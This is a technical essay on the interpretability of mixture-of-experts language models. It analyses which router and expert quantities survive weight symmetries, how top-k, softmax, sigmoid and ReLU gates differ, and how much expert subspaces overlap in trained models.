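Distinct ReLU experts can violate the first condition, because two experts with no output bias both return zero in any region where all their neurons are off. The second condition requires the hidden size to be at least N − 1, as it is in all four models in the earlier table of dimensions. When the second condition holds, every set of k experts is selected for some input.

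The conclusion is the same as for dense gating, except that an expert and its counterpart need to agree only on the inputs for which the layer selects them. The layer's output doesn't depend on what an expert would compute for other tokens, so the layer's function doesn't determine those values. This is a reason to study an expert on the tokens that the router sends it.

An example with four experts and k = 2 shows why the second condition matters. Let x be a single number, and let one layer have the scores (−2x, −x, x, 2x) and another the scores (−3x, −2x, 2x, 3x). Both layers run experts 1 and 2 when x is negative and experts 3 and 4 when it is positive. For any given x, the difference between the two selected scores is the same in both layers, so the gate weights agree as well. The layers therefore compute the same function wherever the scores aren't tied, although no common shift turns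 one set of scores into the other. Experts 1 and 3 never run together, and the function doesn't determine how their router rows compare.

These theorems don't quite cover current models. The proof doesn't allow for the exponentials in SwiGLU experts. The theorems also assume that two layers agree on every x, but a normalised hidden state takes values in only part of the space. Still, for any type of expert, renumbering and common shifts leave the function unchanged, and the argument from selection boundaries holds. Some unusual symmetry involving SwiGLU experts remains possible, but a general rotation of the scores would still send tokens to the wrong experts.

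### Matching experts between separately trained layers

If training from different random seeds produced the same experts in a different order, we should be able to find a reordering that matches them. Tran and colleagues looked for one in image classifiers and GPT-2. They replaced a feed-forward network in a pretrained model with a randomly initialised MoE layer, trained only the new layer, and compared the results across several seeds.

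The experts were matched in two ways. One method compares router rows after subtracting the average row, which removes any common shift. The other compares the experts' weights using matrix products that don't depend on the order of the neurons. Each method picks the renumbering of experts with the smallest total mismatch, and another step then reorders the neurons within each matched pair.

The test of a match was how far the loss rose along the straight line from one set of weights to the other, a quantity known as the loss barrier. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. In image classifiers with 12 layers, dense gating and four experts, the methods chose orderings that ranked, on average, between second and fifth of the 24 possible. These orderings closed more than 96 per cent of the gap between the barrier without matching and the barrier with the best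 ordering. The worst orderings did little better than no matching at all.

The experts in these layers therefore seem to have approximate counterparts, even though their numbering is arbitrary. However, matching is easier here than usual because both layers sit in the same frozen network and receive the same hidden states in the same axes. Comparing router rows from two separately trained models would first require a rotation between their residual streams, as McCann's copies of Pythia-70m did. The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because replacing a single layer often disturbs a pretrained network very little. When Tran and colleagues retrained one ordinary feed-forward layer on a text classification task with different seeds, the barrier was only 0.0003 even without matching. They caution that the low value may just mean that the two solutions started out close together.

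### Router scores and the residual stream

The privileged coordinates belong to the space of router scores. We can still rotate the residual stream, as in a dense model, because the router also reads it through a matrix. Replacing R by RQ⁻¹ cancels a rotation Q:

RQ⁻¹ · Qx = Rx

Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because dividing by the root mean square depends only on the vector's length, and the normalisation's learned constants can be multiplied into the matrices applied to the normalised vector. So the rule that expert 7 runs when its score is high gives coordinate 7 of the residual stream no special role.

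Routing singles out the directions in the stream that affect the choice of experts. Under softmax gates, however, treating the router row r_e as "the direction of expert e" is partly arbitrary, because adding the same vector v to every row adds v·x to every score, and this common shift changes neither the selected experts nor their gate values.

The toy layer from the first section shows how much difference this can make. Its rows were (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Adding v = (−1, 0.5, 1) gives

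- expert 1: (0, 1, 1)
- expert 2: (−0.5, 0.5, 1)
- expert 3: (−1, 0.5, 2)
- expert 4: (−1, 1.5, 2)

For x = (1, 2, −1), the scores change from (2.0, 0.5, −1.0, 1.0) to (1.0, −0.5, −2.0, 0.0). Experts 1 and 4 still run with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is unchanged for every x. But expert 1 now has the row that expert 4 had before. Comparing expert 1's row with a known feature direction, such as one for French text, could therefore give very different similarities for the two equivalent sets of weights.

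Only differences between rows are free of this problem. Here r_1 − r_4 is (1, −0.5, −1) in both versions. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary where the two experts tie, and it shows which inputs raise one expert's score relative to the other's. We need a convention to give each expert its own direction. Subtracting the average row from every row treats all the experts alike. Statisticians often set one expert's row to zero instead. *On Expert Estimation in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this because otherwise even unlimited data couldn't determine the rows. Each remaining row then describes that expert's score relative to the reference expert's.

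Training may determine which of the equivalent routers is found in practice. Weight decay penalises the sum of the rows' squared lengths, which is smallest among these routers when the average row is zero. A router trained with enough weight decay could therefore have nearly centred rows. The average row is easy to compute and worth checking before interpreting a row by itself.

The freedom to shift also means that the experts aren't strictly a basis under softmax gates. Subtracting the average score removes the common shift and leaves only N − 1 independent numbers. With three experts, the three axes become three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three superposed features in the first section have the same arrangement, but here the layer imposes it regardless of the data. With N experts, the cosine of the angle is −1/(N − 1), which gives about 90.5 degrees for 128 experts. This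 hardly changes the geometry of a large model, but a single score, such as 3, still can't be interpreted without the others.

### Thresholds, jumps and sub-networks

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024) point out in *ReMoE* that top-k selection and ReLU have a common form. Both keep a value p_e if it reaches a threshold t and replace it with zero otherwise. The threshold is always zero for ReLU, but for top-k selection it is the k-th largest value, so it changes from token to token.

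Whether an expert runs therefore depends on its competitors' scores as well as its own, unlike a ReLU neuron's state, which depends only on the neuron's own input. In the toy layer, expert 4 runs with a score of 1.0, but tripling expert 2's score from 0.5 to 1.5 would stop expert 4 from running, even with its own score unchanged. So the scores can't be scaled separately as ReLU neurons can, since tripling a neuron's input never changes its sign.

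Competition between experts makes an expert's activity harder to interpret than a neuron's. An expert may be inactive because the token contains nothing relevant to it, or because other experts scored higher. Exactly k experts run for every token, even when none suits it well.

The two operations also differ at the threshold. ReLU's output has a bend at zero but no gap, because a neuron that is about to switch off contributes almost nothing. An expert can contribute a great deal until the moment it loses its place. When experts i and j tie for the last place with gate weight g, swapping them changes the layer's output by

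g · (E_j(x) − E_i(x))

Suppose that experts 2 and 4 in the toy layer tie at a score of 1.0, and that expert 2 would return (2, −1, 0) while expert 4 returns (0, 3, 1). The gate weight is 0.27, so switching from expert 4 to expert 2 makes the output jump by 0.27 · (2, −4, −1) ≈ (0.54, −1.08, −0.27). The jump is about three-quarters as long as the output vector. With k = 1 and a gate weight of 1, the output would change by the full difference between the experts' outputs.

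A larger k limits the jump, because the smallest of k weights that sum to one is at most 1/k. For k = 8, the jump is at most an eighth of the difference between the two experts' outputs. In models that use a balancing bias to select experts, experts that tie for selection can have different gate weights. Swapping them then changes the sum used to normalize the weights, so the weights of the other selected experts jump too.

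The layer's output jumps where experts i and j tie for the last of the k places, which requires (r_i − r_j)·x = 0. Exact ties are rare, and the layer is continuous everywhere else, but the jumps still help to identify the experts. Like the GELU group, the symmetry group for softmax top-k routing has no separate scalings that would let us recover the axes from the symmetries alone. But someone who could only query the layer could find the boundaries where the output jumps, and from them the directions of the differences r_i − r_j, without knowing how the experts were numbered.

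Finally, a ReLU neuron's activation multiplies one fixed output vector, so it determines exactly what the neuron adds to the residual stream. An expert's gate weight multiplies the expert's whole output, E_e(x), which can point in a different direction for each token. We can therefore know that expert 7 ran with weight 0.3 and still know little about what it added.

### Softmax, sigmoid and ReLU gates

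The choice of gate function determines which changes remain besides renumbering. The table assumes a linear router and no selection bias.

| Gate rule | Absorbable changes besides renumbering | Output when an expert switches |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the selected scores, k = 1 | common shift, common positive rescaling | jumps |
| Softmax over the selected scores, k above 1 | common shift | jumps |
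| Softmax over all scores, then selection | common shift | jumps |
| Sigmoid, then division by the selected total, k above 1 | none | jumps |
| ReLU without top-k selection | separate positive scaling of each score | changes continuously |

Tran and colleagues note the extra rescaling at k = 1 and exclude that case from their theorems. The extra rescaling disappears if the softmax runs over all the scores before selection. In the toy layer, expert 1 would then have a gate weight of 0.61, and doubling all the scores would raise it to 0.84.

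With sigmoid gates, adding the same constant to every score changes the weights, even when they are divided by their total over the selected experts. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but lowering both scores by 3 gives 0.69 and 0.31. Because the absolute level of the scores matters, each router row has a definite direction and the expert axes form a full basis. When all the selected scores are very negative, such a shift barely changes the weights, because the sigmoid is then almost an exponential and the gate is almost a softmax.

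A less common option is to change the scores, as in the Laplace gate that Nguyen and colleagues study. It replaces the dot product r_e·x with −‖a_e − x‖, the negative distance between the hidden state and a learned point a_e. Moving all the points by the same vector changes the distances by different amounts, so each expert has a definite location in the hidden space. Their theory concerns small statistical models with linear experts and no top-k selection, which are very different from language models.

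ReLU gates are the closest to ordinary neurons. In *ReMoE*, the gate weight is ReLU(s_e), and every expert with a positive score runs. The number of active experts can vary, and in a trained model rare tokens tended to activate more experts than common ones such as "the". Multiplying one expert's score by 3 and dividing its W_down by 3 leaves the function unchanged, so the symmetry group is exactly the ReLU group of permutations and positive scalings. The result about rays therefore applies, and the group alone determines the expert axes. The output doesn't jump when an expert switches off, because the expert's weight has already fallen to zero.

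Wang, Zhu and Chen illustrate the contrast with two experts and k = 1. If a small update moves the softmax values from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the gate weights jump from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). With ReLU gates, a comparable swap would move them from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01). They also followed a fixed set of tokens through training and counted how many experts switched on or off at each update. With 16 or 32 experts, the share that switched was two to three times higher under top-k routing. Each expert's set of tokens is therefore less stable during top-k training, which could make it harder for the expert to settle into one role.

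Their trained models, which had eight experts and 182 million active parameters each, differed in a way that fits this explanation. Most experts in the top-k model received roughly equal shares of tokens from each of six text sources. In one layer of the ReLU model, a single expert received more than half of the tokens from scientific papers, code and technical questions, and far fewer from the other sources. But another expert in that layer received nearly all occurrences of "flower", "Argentina" and "Methods", which have no obvious common meaning. The ReLU model also ran most of its experts during the first hundred or so training steps and could vary how many it ran afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the specialisation.

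### Expert groups and load balancing

Some MoE layers use group-limited routing, which divides the experts into fixed groups, often because each group sits on different hardware. The layer ranks the groups, for example by their highest expert score, keeps the best few, and picks the top k experts from those groups.

This reduces the number of allowed renumberings. Suppose the toy layer has the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} and keeps one group. With scores of (2.0, 0.5, −1.0, 1.0), it keeps the first group and runs experts 1 and 2, although expert 4 has a higher score than expert 2. If experts 2 and 4 exchange numbers, the layer instead runs the experts originally numbered 1 and 4 for the same token. A renumbering can therefore only reorder experts within groups, exchange whole groups, or do both, which leaves 8 of the 24 orderings here. With 256 experts in 8 groups of 32, this restriction rules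 out nearly all orderings. Adding the same constant to all the scores still has no effect, but adding a constant to only one group's scores can change which groups the layer keeps.

In a true hierarchical mixture, one router weights the groups and a separate router weights the experts within each group. Adding the same vector to every router row in a softmax doesn't change its output, and that vector can differ from one softmax to the next. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set one row to zero at the upper level and another within every group. Router rows from different groups have no common reference point, so comparing them directly would be meaningless.

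Load balancing can make training depend on the scale of the router scores even when the model's output does not. In a model with k = 1 and a softmax over the selected score, doubling all the scores doesn't affect the output but can change the balancing loss. Renumbering the experts doesn't change the loss, because it treats them all alike. If the loss uses softmax probabilities, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it either.

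ReLU routing gives a clearer example. *ReMoE* uses one penalty to limit the number of active experts and to balance them. For a single layer it comes to

L = average over tokens of Σ_e f_e · ReLU(s_e)

where f_e is the share of tokens that activate expert e, divided by the target share k/N. During training, the coefficient on this penalty rises when too many experts are active and falls when too few are. Doubling expert e's score and halving its W_down leaves the function unchanged but doubles that expert's term in L. Training therefore favours small scores and large output weights, even though the architecture allows any positive scaling.

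A general rotation of the scores would also change either kind of balancing loss, because the loss sums terms for individual experts. Balancing is therefore another reason, besides the selection step, for training to treat the expert axes differently from other axes. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick proved that, with softmax routers, balancing also tends to damp directions that all hidden states share. This affects what the router reads from the residual stream but does not change which axes are privileged.

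Balancing also keeps the choice of experts dependent on the token. If a router sent every token to the same k experts, all the hidden states would fall on the same side of the selection boundaries. The boundaries would still exist, but they would have no more effect than a ReLU whose input is always positive.

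## What is privileged inside an expert's contribution

Because top-k routing privileges the expert index, it makes sense to ask what one expert added to the residual stream for a given token. The answer is the vector g_e W_down h. If w_j is column j of W_down, then

g_e W_down h = Σ_j g_e h_j w_j

so neuron j adds a multiple of its own output vector w_j. A researcher could look for meaning in several parts of this expression: the gate weight, the neurons, the output vectors or the subspace they span. The test is the same as for the router scores. If we rewrite the expert's weights without changing what the expert computes, a privileged part has to come through unchanged.

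### The symmetries of a SwiGLU neuron

With a = W_gate x and b = W_up x, the activation of neuron j is h_j = Swish(a_j)·b_j. As in any feed-forward network, we can reorder the neurons without changing the expert's output. We can also multiply row j of W_up by a nonzero constant c and divide the neuron's output vector w_j by c. This multiplies h_j by c, so the product h_j w_j stays the same.

The constant c can be negative because b_j enters the formula linearly. The neuron from the first section has a gate value of 2, an up value of 0.5 and an activation of 0.88. If its output vector is (2, 0, −4), it contributes (1.76, 0, −3.52). With c = −2, the activation becomes −1.76 and the output vector becomes (−1, 0, 2), which gives the same contribution.

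The gate row can't be rescaled or sign-flipped in the same way. Doubling the gate value doesn't simply double the activation, since Swish(2) is 1.76 while 2·Swish(1) is 1.46. Flipping the gate value's sign also changes the activation's magnitude, since Swish(−2) is −0.24.

To show that no other change works, suppose that invertible matrices A_gate and A_up act on a and b, and that a matrix B describes the effect on the activations:

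Swish(A_gate a) ⊙ (A_up b) = B(Swish(a) ⊙ b) for all a and b

Here a and b must be able to vary independently, which requires a hidden size at least twice the expert's width. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-30B-A3B both meet this condition. Comparing the coefficients of b_j in row i gives

(A_up)_ij · Swish((A_gate a)_i) = B_ij · Swish(a_j)

If row i of A_up had non-zero entries in columns j and l, then Swish((A_gate a)_i) would depend only on a_j and also only on a_l, so it would have to be constant, which it isn't. So A_up has one non-zero entry in each row, which makes it a permutation times a scaling, and the gate has to use the same permutation. A scale factor s on the gate must satisfy Swish(sz) = t·Swish(z) for some constant t. Near zero, Swish(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4. Matching the linear terms gives t = s and matching the quadratic terms gives t = s², so s = 1.

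The allowed changes of h are therefore permutations and non-zero scalings, as for the power functions in the earlier table. A ReLU neuron fixes a ray, but a SwiGLU neuron fixes only the line through w_j and −w_j. It can push the residual stream either way along this line, and the choice of positive direction is arbitrary. Someone who collects only the texts with the highest positive activations will miss the cases where the neuron pushes the other way.

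Activation size is also partly arbitrary. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, avoid this problem by scoring a neuron on its whole contribution:

importance = √(Σ over tokens of (g_e h_j)²) · ‖w_j‖

Rescaling the neuron does not change this score. But Herbst and colleagues choose neurons for their probes by the difference in mean activation between two classes of tokens, which depends on each neuron's scale. The problem may be small in practice, because weight decay favours the value of c at which the neuron's up row and output vector have equal length.

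DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 leave less freedom to rescale because they bound the up values. The bounds are symmetric about zero, so c = −1 still leaves the output unchanged, but other values of c change it whenever the bound takes effect.

The derivation covers changes that preserve the expert's output for any weights, but particular weights can have extra symmetries. Suppose two neurons use the same two input directions in opposite roles, adding Swish(p)·q·w and −Swish(q)·p·w. Since Swish(−z) = Swish(z) − z, flipping the sign of both gates subtracts pq·w from one contribution and adds it to the other, so the sum doesn't change. Training is unlikely to produce such a pair exactly.

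### An expert without a nonlinearity

How much of this structure comes from routing? We can find out by keeping the router and making the experts linear. Deleting Swish isn't enough, because h_j = a_j b_j is still nonlinear, and (A_gate a)_i can't be a multiple of both a_j and a_l. We have to delete the gate branch as well, which leaves

E(x) = W_down W_up x

Now we can replace W_up by M W_up and W_down by W_down M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, without changing the expert's output, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. For example, suppose two neurons have output vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and h = (3, 1). They contribute (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If M rotates h by 45 degrees, they contribute (1, −1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) instead. Both pairs add up to (3, 1, 0), so the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

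Without the nonlinearity inside each expert, only the division of hidden coordinates into blocks, one per expert, would be privileged. The experts would have the same structure as attention heads, with gate weights in place of attention patterns, and their individual hidden coordinates would have no meaning. Routing therefore privileges the blocks, and the nonlinearity privileges the neurons within them.

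The toy experts in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) are close to this. They compress a long list of features into a few hidden values, h = Wx, and reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Because the same matrix encodes and decodes, replacing W with QW leaves the reconstruction unchanged when Q is a rotation or reflection, but not for every invertible Q. That freedom still leaves no hidden coordinate special. The ReLU acts on the reconstructed features, so it makes sense to study the directions that W assigns to the features.

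Independent component analysis and independent subspace analysis differ in the same way. Independent component analysis starts from recordings that mix several signals, such as two microphones that both pick up two voices, and looks for the linear unmixing that makes the recovered signals statistically independent. If at most one signal has a normal distribution, the method recovers the signals up to order, scale and sign, the same freedom that SwiGLU neurons have. Independent subspace analysis requires independence only between groups of signals. It can recover the subspace of each group, but any invertible mixing within a group fits equally well, as it does within a linear expert.

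The comparison also helps explain why the nonlinearity matters. Independent normal signals with equal variances stay independent after a rotation, so their statistics don't single out any axes. A linear expert's function doesn't single out any either. But the two statistical methods find axes in the data, while a SwiGLU expert's axes come from how it responds to every possible input.

### Gate weights, output subspaces, averages and singular vectors

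The table applies the test to each part of an expert's contribution, not just its neurons, assuming softmax gates with k above 1 or normalised sigmoid gates. An entry of "architecture" in the last column means that the architecture singles out the object and training determines its value or direction.

| Part of the contribution | Survives rewriting the expert? | What singles it out |
|---|---|---|
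| Gate weight g_e | yes | architecture |
| One neuron's contribution g_e h_j w_j | yes | architecture |
| Line through w_j | yes | architecture |
| Subspace spanned by all the w_j | yes | architecture, if the expert is narrower than the stream |
| Average output | yes | the data |
| Singular vectors of W_down | no | the analyst's choice |

The gate weight is a single number and doesn't specify a direction in the residual stream. With ReLU gates, its value isn't fixed either, since we can rescale it against W_down. It is also a poor measure of how much an expert contributes. In the toy layer, expert 1's gate weight is 2.7 times that of expert 4, but its contribution is only about 1.9 times as long. Herbst and colleagues note that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and that its output may still be close to zero. To find texts on which an expert is active, they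 start from the update it writes to the residual stream.

An expert's output subspace contains everything the expert can write to the residual stream. Its dimension is at most the expert's width, which is 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the stream has 2,048 dimensions. Reordering or rescaling neurons doesn't change the subspace, and even a linear expert has one. Angles between two experts' subspaces are meaningful because the changes of basis that the model can absorb in the residual stream are essentially rotations, which preserve angles. In gpt-oss-20b, however, an expert has as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the subspace can be the whole space, and the architecture then doesn't rule out any output direction.

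An expert's average output is a definite vector, but it depends on the text used to compute it. Suppose an expert returns (3, 0) for code and (−3, 1) for prose. On an equal mix, the average is (0, 0.5), which resembles neither output. On a corpus that is 90 per cent code, the average is (2.4, 0.1).

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, use these averages to decide which experts to remove from a model. They average over all the calibration tokens, not just those the router sends to the expert. By Tran and colleagues' theorem, the layer's function doesn't determine an expert's output on tokens that aren't routed to it, so the average partly reflects behaviour that the model never uses.

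They stack the average outputs of a layer's experts into a matrix and estimate how many directions the averages really occupy. If p_j is the share of the j-th squared singular value in the total, one of their measures is

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j)

Another measure, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of those squares. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 64 experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128, these measures never exceeded about 65 per cent of the number of experts. Wang, Tao and colleagues interpret this as redundancy.

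I think the evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2,048 dimensions, 128 random directions of equal length would have an effective rank of about 124 but a stable rank of only about 82, or 64 per cent, so a stable rank at that level is not a sign of redundancy. The lower effective rank does need an explanation, but differences in length could be part of it. Four perpendicular averages with lengths 3, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 2.3, even though none duplicates another. The pruning results are better evidence, because the paper's methods had the best average performance among those compared when half or three-quarters of the experts were kept.

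One of these methods also uses the standard deviation of each coordinate of an expert's output. These standard deviations depend on the axes of the residual stream, which the architecture doesn't privilege, even if Adam makes a few of them unusual. For example, suppose one expert's output alternates between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another's between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, so the method would treat the experts as identical. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the standard deviations become (0, 1.41) for one expert and (1.41, 0) for the other, and the squared distance between the experts rises from 0 to 4.

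The last candidates are the singular vectors of W_down. A singular value decomposition factors W_down as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, ordered by how strongly the matrix can write to them. They look like a natural basis for an expert's output, and *SD-MoE* (Huang, Dong et al., 2026) uses them as one.

But rescaling the neurons changes the singular vectors. Suppose an expert has output vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The leading singular vector is at an angle of about 32 degrees to the first axis. If we triple the second output vector and divide the matching row of W_up by 3, the expert computes the same function, but the angle becomes 43 degrees. If we instead shrink that vector to a third of its original length and triple the row, the angle becomes 6 degrees. So the leading singular vector depends on how the neurons are scaled, and the expert's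 function determines it only if we add a scaling rule, such as giving each neuron's up row and output vector the same length. Models that bound the up values come closer to having such a rule built in, because sign flips leave U unchanged.

### Why the sum doesn't determine its parts

Each expert computes its own output during the forward pass, so anyone running the model can record exactly what each expert adds to the sum. Kimi K3 normalises the sum, so they also need to record the divisor, which is a single number.

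The residual stream keeps only the total. We could recover the terms from it by linear algebra if the active experts' output subspaces were independent, as the standard forms of independent component and subspace analysis require. Their combined dimension would then have to fit into the space they write to. With the dimensions given earlier, it doesn't:

| Model | Dimensions of the shared space | Active experts × width | Ratio |
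|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 6 × 3,072 = 18,432 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,584 | 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 8 × 768 = 6,144 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 4 × 2,880 = 11,520 | 4.0 |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert has 768 neurons and writes to a 2,048-dimensional space, so two experts could have separate output subspaces, but three can't. The eight active experts have 6,144 neurons in total, which is 4,096 more than the dimensions of that space. Any given sum of their outputs is therefore compatible with at least a 4,096-dimensional family of neuron activations.

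This calculation assumes that each expert uses its full width. An output matrix could have a lower rank, with columns that span fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Measurements in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) show that the rank is not low enough to change the result. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the leading 128 singular directions of an expert's output matrix account for an average of 39 per cent of the sum of squared singular values. No later direction has a larger singular value than the leading ones, so the other 61 per cent must be spread over at least 199 more. The average rank is therefore at least about 327, and eight experts of that rank would need some 2,600 dimensions, more than the model's 2,048. The same calculation gives about 3,000 for OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that also has 2,048 dimensions and runs 8 experts at a time.

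Suppose, for example, that expert 1 can write only to the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional stream, and expert 4 only to the last two. Their outputs could sum to (2, 5, 1) as (2, 5, 0) plus (0, 0, 1), as (2, 1, 0) plus (0, 4, 1), or with any other division of the 5. A later layer that reads the stream through a matrix can't isolate everything expert 1 wrote, because anything it reads from the second coordinate includes expert 4's share.

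Real experts are nonlinear functions of one shared input, so many of the splits that linear algebra allows would never occur. A component with enough information about the experts might still estimate the correct split. But the architecture defines the split exactly only inside the layer and doesn't preserve it in the residual stream.

### How much the subspaces overlap in trained models

The dimension count shows that some overlap is unavoidable but not whether trained experts share their most important directions. The ZAYA report compares the leading 128 singular directions of the output matrices for every pair of experts in a layer. If Q_i and Q_j hold these directions as columns, the overlap is

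s = ‖Q_iᵀQ_j‖² / 128

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces would score 128/2,048 = 0.0625 on average.

| Model | Experts per layer | Mean output overlap | Multiple of the random value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-8B | 16 | 0.099 | 1.58 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 32 | 0.117 | 1.88 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 0.087 | 1.40 |
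| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 0.085 | 1.36 |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the excess over the random value is about what two experts would show if they shared three of their 128 leading directions completely and were otherwise unrelated. ZAYA1-8B's developers use the comparison only to check that its experts haven't collapsed into copies of one another, and they warn that it isn't a complete measure of specialisation. The comparison also covers less than half of what the matrices can write, and it depends on how training happened to scale the neurons.

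Huang and colleagues' results look very different. In a DeepSeek model, they found a similarity between experts of about 0.8 for the top 1 per cent of singular directions and about 0.1 for later ones. However, their measure is the cosine of the smallest angle between two subspaces, so one shared direction is enough for a score of 1, even if all the others are perpendicular. Their plot also isn't labelled by weight matrix, so it may describe what the experts read instead of what they write. The two sets of measurements are compatible if experts share a few strong directions and little else.

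Another approach compares the experts' functions instead of their weights. An expert's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, and it stays the same if the weights are rewritten without changing the function. In the single-author preprint *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, Liu (2026) averaged each expert's Jacobian over a dataset and compared the averages between experts. The mean cosine similarity was between 0.03 and 0.09 in the layers of Mistral-8×7B and at most 0.001 in those of Qwen1.5-MoE. The experts are clearly not copies of each other. However, two unrelated matrices with millions of entries would typically have a cosine within 0.001 of zero, so by that standard Mistral's experts have a small but real component in common.

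The broadest survey concerns the experts' inputs. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, recorded the hidden states that enter the router at three layers in each of six models. For each expert, they took the tokens the router sent to it, subtracted the average hidden state and found the 128 directions in which the rest varied most. They measured the distance between two such subspaces by the angles θ_i between them:

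distance = √(average of sin²θ_i)

This is 0 when the subspaces coincide and 1 when they are perpendicular. To judge whether a distance is large, they compared it with the variation inside a single expert's set of tokens. Around each of many sampled tokens, they took the 256 nearest hidden states and found the 128 main directions of that neighbourhood alone. Their index is

(average distance between two experts) / (average distance between an expert and its own neighbourhoods)

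Across the 18 layers, the index ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. So an expert's main input directions differ about as much from another expert's as from the directions in a small region of its own tokens. If every expert handled a separate set of directions, the index should be well above 1.

The index does not show how large the distances are. At layer 12 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average distance between experts was 0.857, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.27 on the scale of the ZAYA report, about four times the random value. The ZAYA report found an overlap of only 0.092 for the experts' input matrices in a later version of this model. Much of the overlap Tian and colleagues found therefore probably comes from the hidden states, which vary in similar directions whichever expert receives them.

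The index also misses differences in location between experts' tokens, because subtracting the average removes them. If one expert's tokens cluster around (10, 0, 0) and another's around (−10, 0, 0), and both clusters spread out only in the last two coordinates, their subspaces are identical and the distance is 0, even though a linear router could separate them perfectly. The index covers only experts with enough tokens to fit a subspace, which in the Qwen3 layers meant about 80 of 128, so it may miss the most specialised ones. A 128-dimensional subspace fitted to 256 points is also noisy, and this noise could raise the distances within experts and lower the index. The index also doesn't measure experts' outputs, which can differ even when the experts read the same directions.

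The experts overlap, but they aren't interchangeable. For each token, Tian and colleagues compared the selected experts with another set of equal size and similar popularity. The other set's subspaces always left more of the hidden state unexplained, by a factor of 1.01 to 1.90.

They then asked whether the selected experts, which run in parallel, complement each other. They ordered the experts by router score and calculated how much of the hidden state each one explained that the experts ranked above it had not, for 39 combinations of layer and rank in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. When they replaced only the expert itself and kept the higher-ranked experts fixed, the selected expert added more than its replacement in all 39. When they replaced the higher-ranked experts too, the selected expert seemed to add less in all 39, but this comparison is misleading because the original higher-ranked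 experts suit the token well and leave less for any later expert to explain.

The selected expert's advantage was nevertheless smaller with the experts that actually preceded it than with others. For the second expert at layer 8 of OLMoE, the lead over the best unselected expert was 4.0 percentage points of the unexplained part, but it would have been 11.4 points with different preceding experts. The lead was smaller with the actual preceding experts in all 39 cases, whereas we would expect it to be larger if the router chose experts that explain what the others leave unexplained.

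An expert whose input directions are already covered can still improve the model's predictions. Tian and colleagues kept the selected experts fixed and added their outputs one at a time in order of score. Adding another expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. At layer 16 of OLMoE, adding the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091, while adding the eighth lowered it by 0.003.

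## Experts as narrow as a single neuron

Someone who knows which experts ran still knows little about what they wrote, because each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons. That gap closes if we shrink the expert to a single neuron, with one input vector u_e and one output vector v_e:

E_e(x) = σ(u_e·x) v_e

Researchers call this a rank-1 expert, because it reads along one direction and writes along one direction. The layer's output becomes

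y = Σ h_e v_e, with h_e = g_e σ(u_e·x)

This is the formula for a feed-forward network with N neurons, of which at most k are active at a time. The expert index and the neuron index label the same coordinate. The activation h_e is unusual because it depends on x through the router as well as through u_e, and it is zero whenever k other experts have higher router scores.

A wide expert without a nonlinearity has no special hidden coordinates, since any invertible matrix M can mix them. At width one, M is just a non-zero number and there is nothing to mix, so top-k routing alone singles out the line through v_e. Only at this width does expert selection single out directions as fully as an elementwise nonlinearity does in a dense network. Adding a SiLU (Swish) activation also removes the freedom to rescale, so under softmax gates the function determines v_e completely.

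*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) shows that the gated units of current dense models can be seen as a mixture of rank-1 linear experts. Each row of W_up acts as a one-neuron expert and Swish(W_gate x) supplies the gate weights, so only the top-k selection is missing.

### What a wider expert loses

Suppose we add a second neuron to an expert, so that its neurons have output vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With activations (3, 0) the expert writes (3, 0, 0), and with activations (0, 3) it writes (0, 3, 0), possibly at the same gate weight. The expert index now determines only the plane that contains the output, or a larger subspace if the expert has more neurons.

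An MoE layer can be written as one wide network whatever the width of its experts. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* by joining all the experts' neurons into one long vector and multiplying each neuron by its expert's gate weight. But when an expert has more than one neuron, its neurons switch on and off together. The table compares three ways to divide a layer of 1,024 neurons into experts when 128 neurons run for each token.

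| Expert width | Experts | Selected | Possible sets of running neurons | Dimensions one expert can write to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 128 | about 10^166 | 1 |
| 16 | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion | up to 16 |
| 128 | 8 | 1 | 8 | up to 128 |

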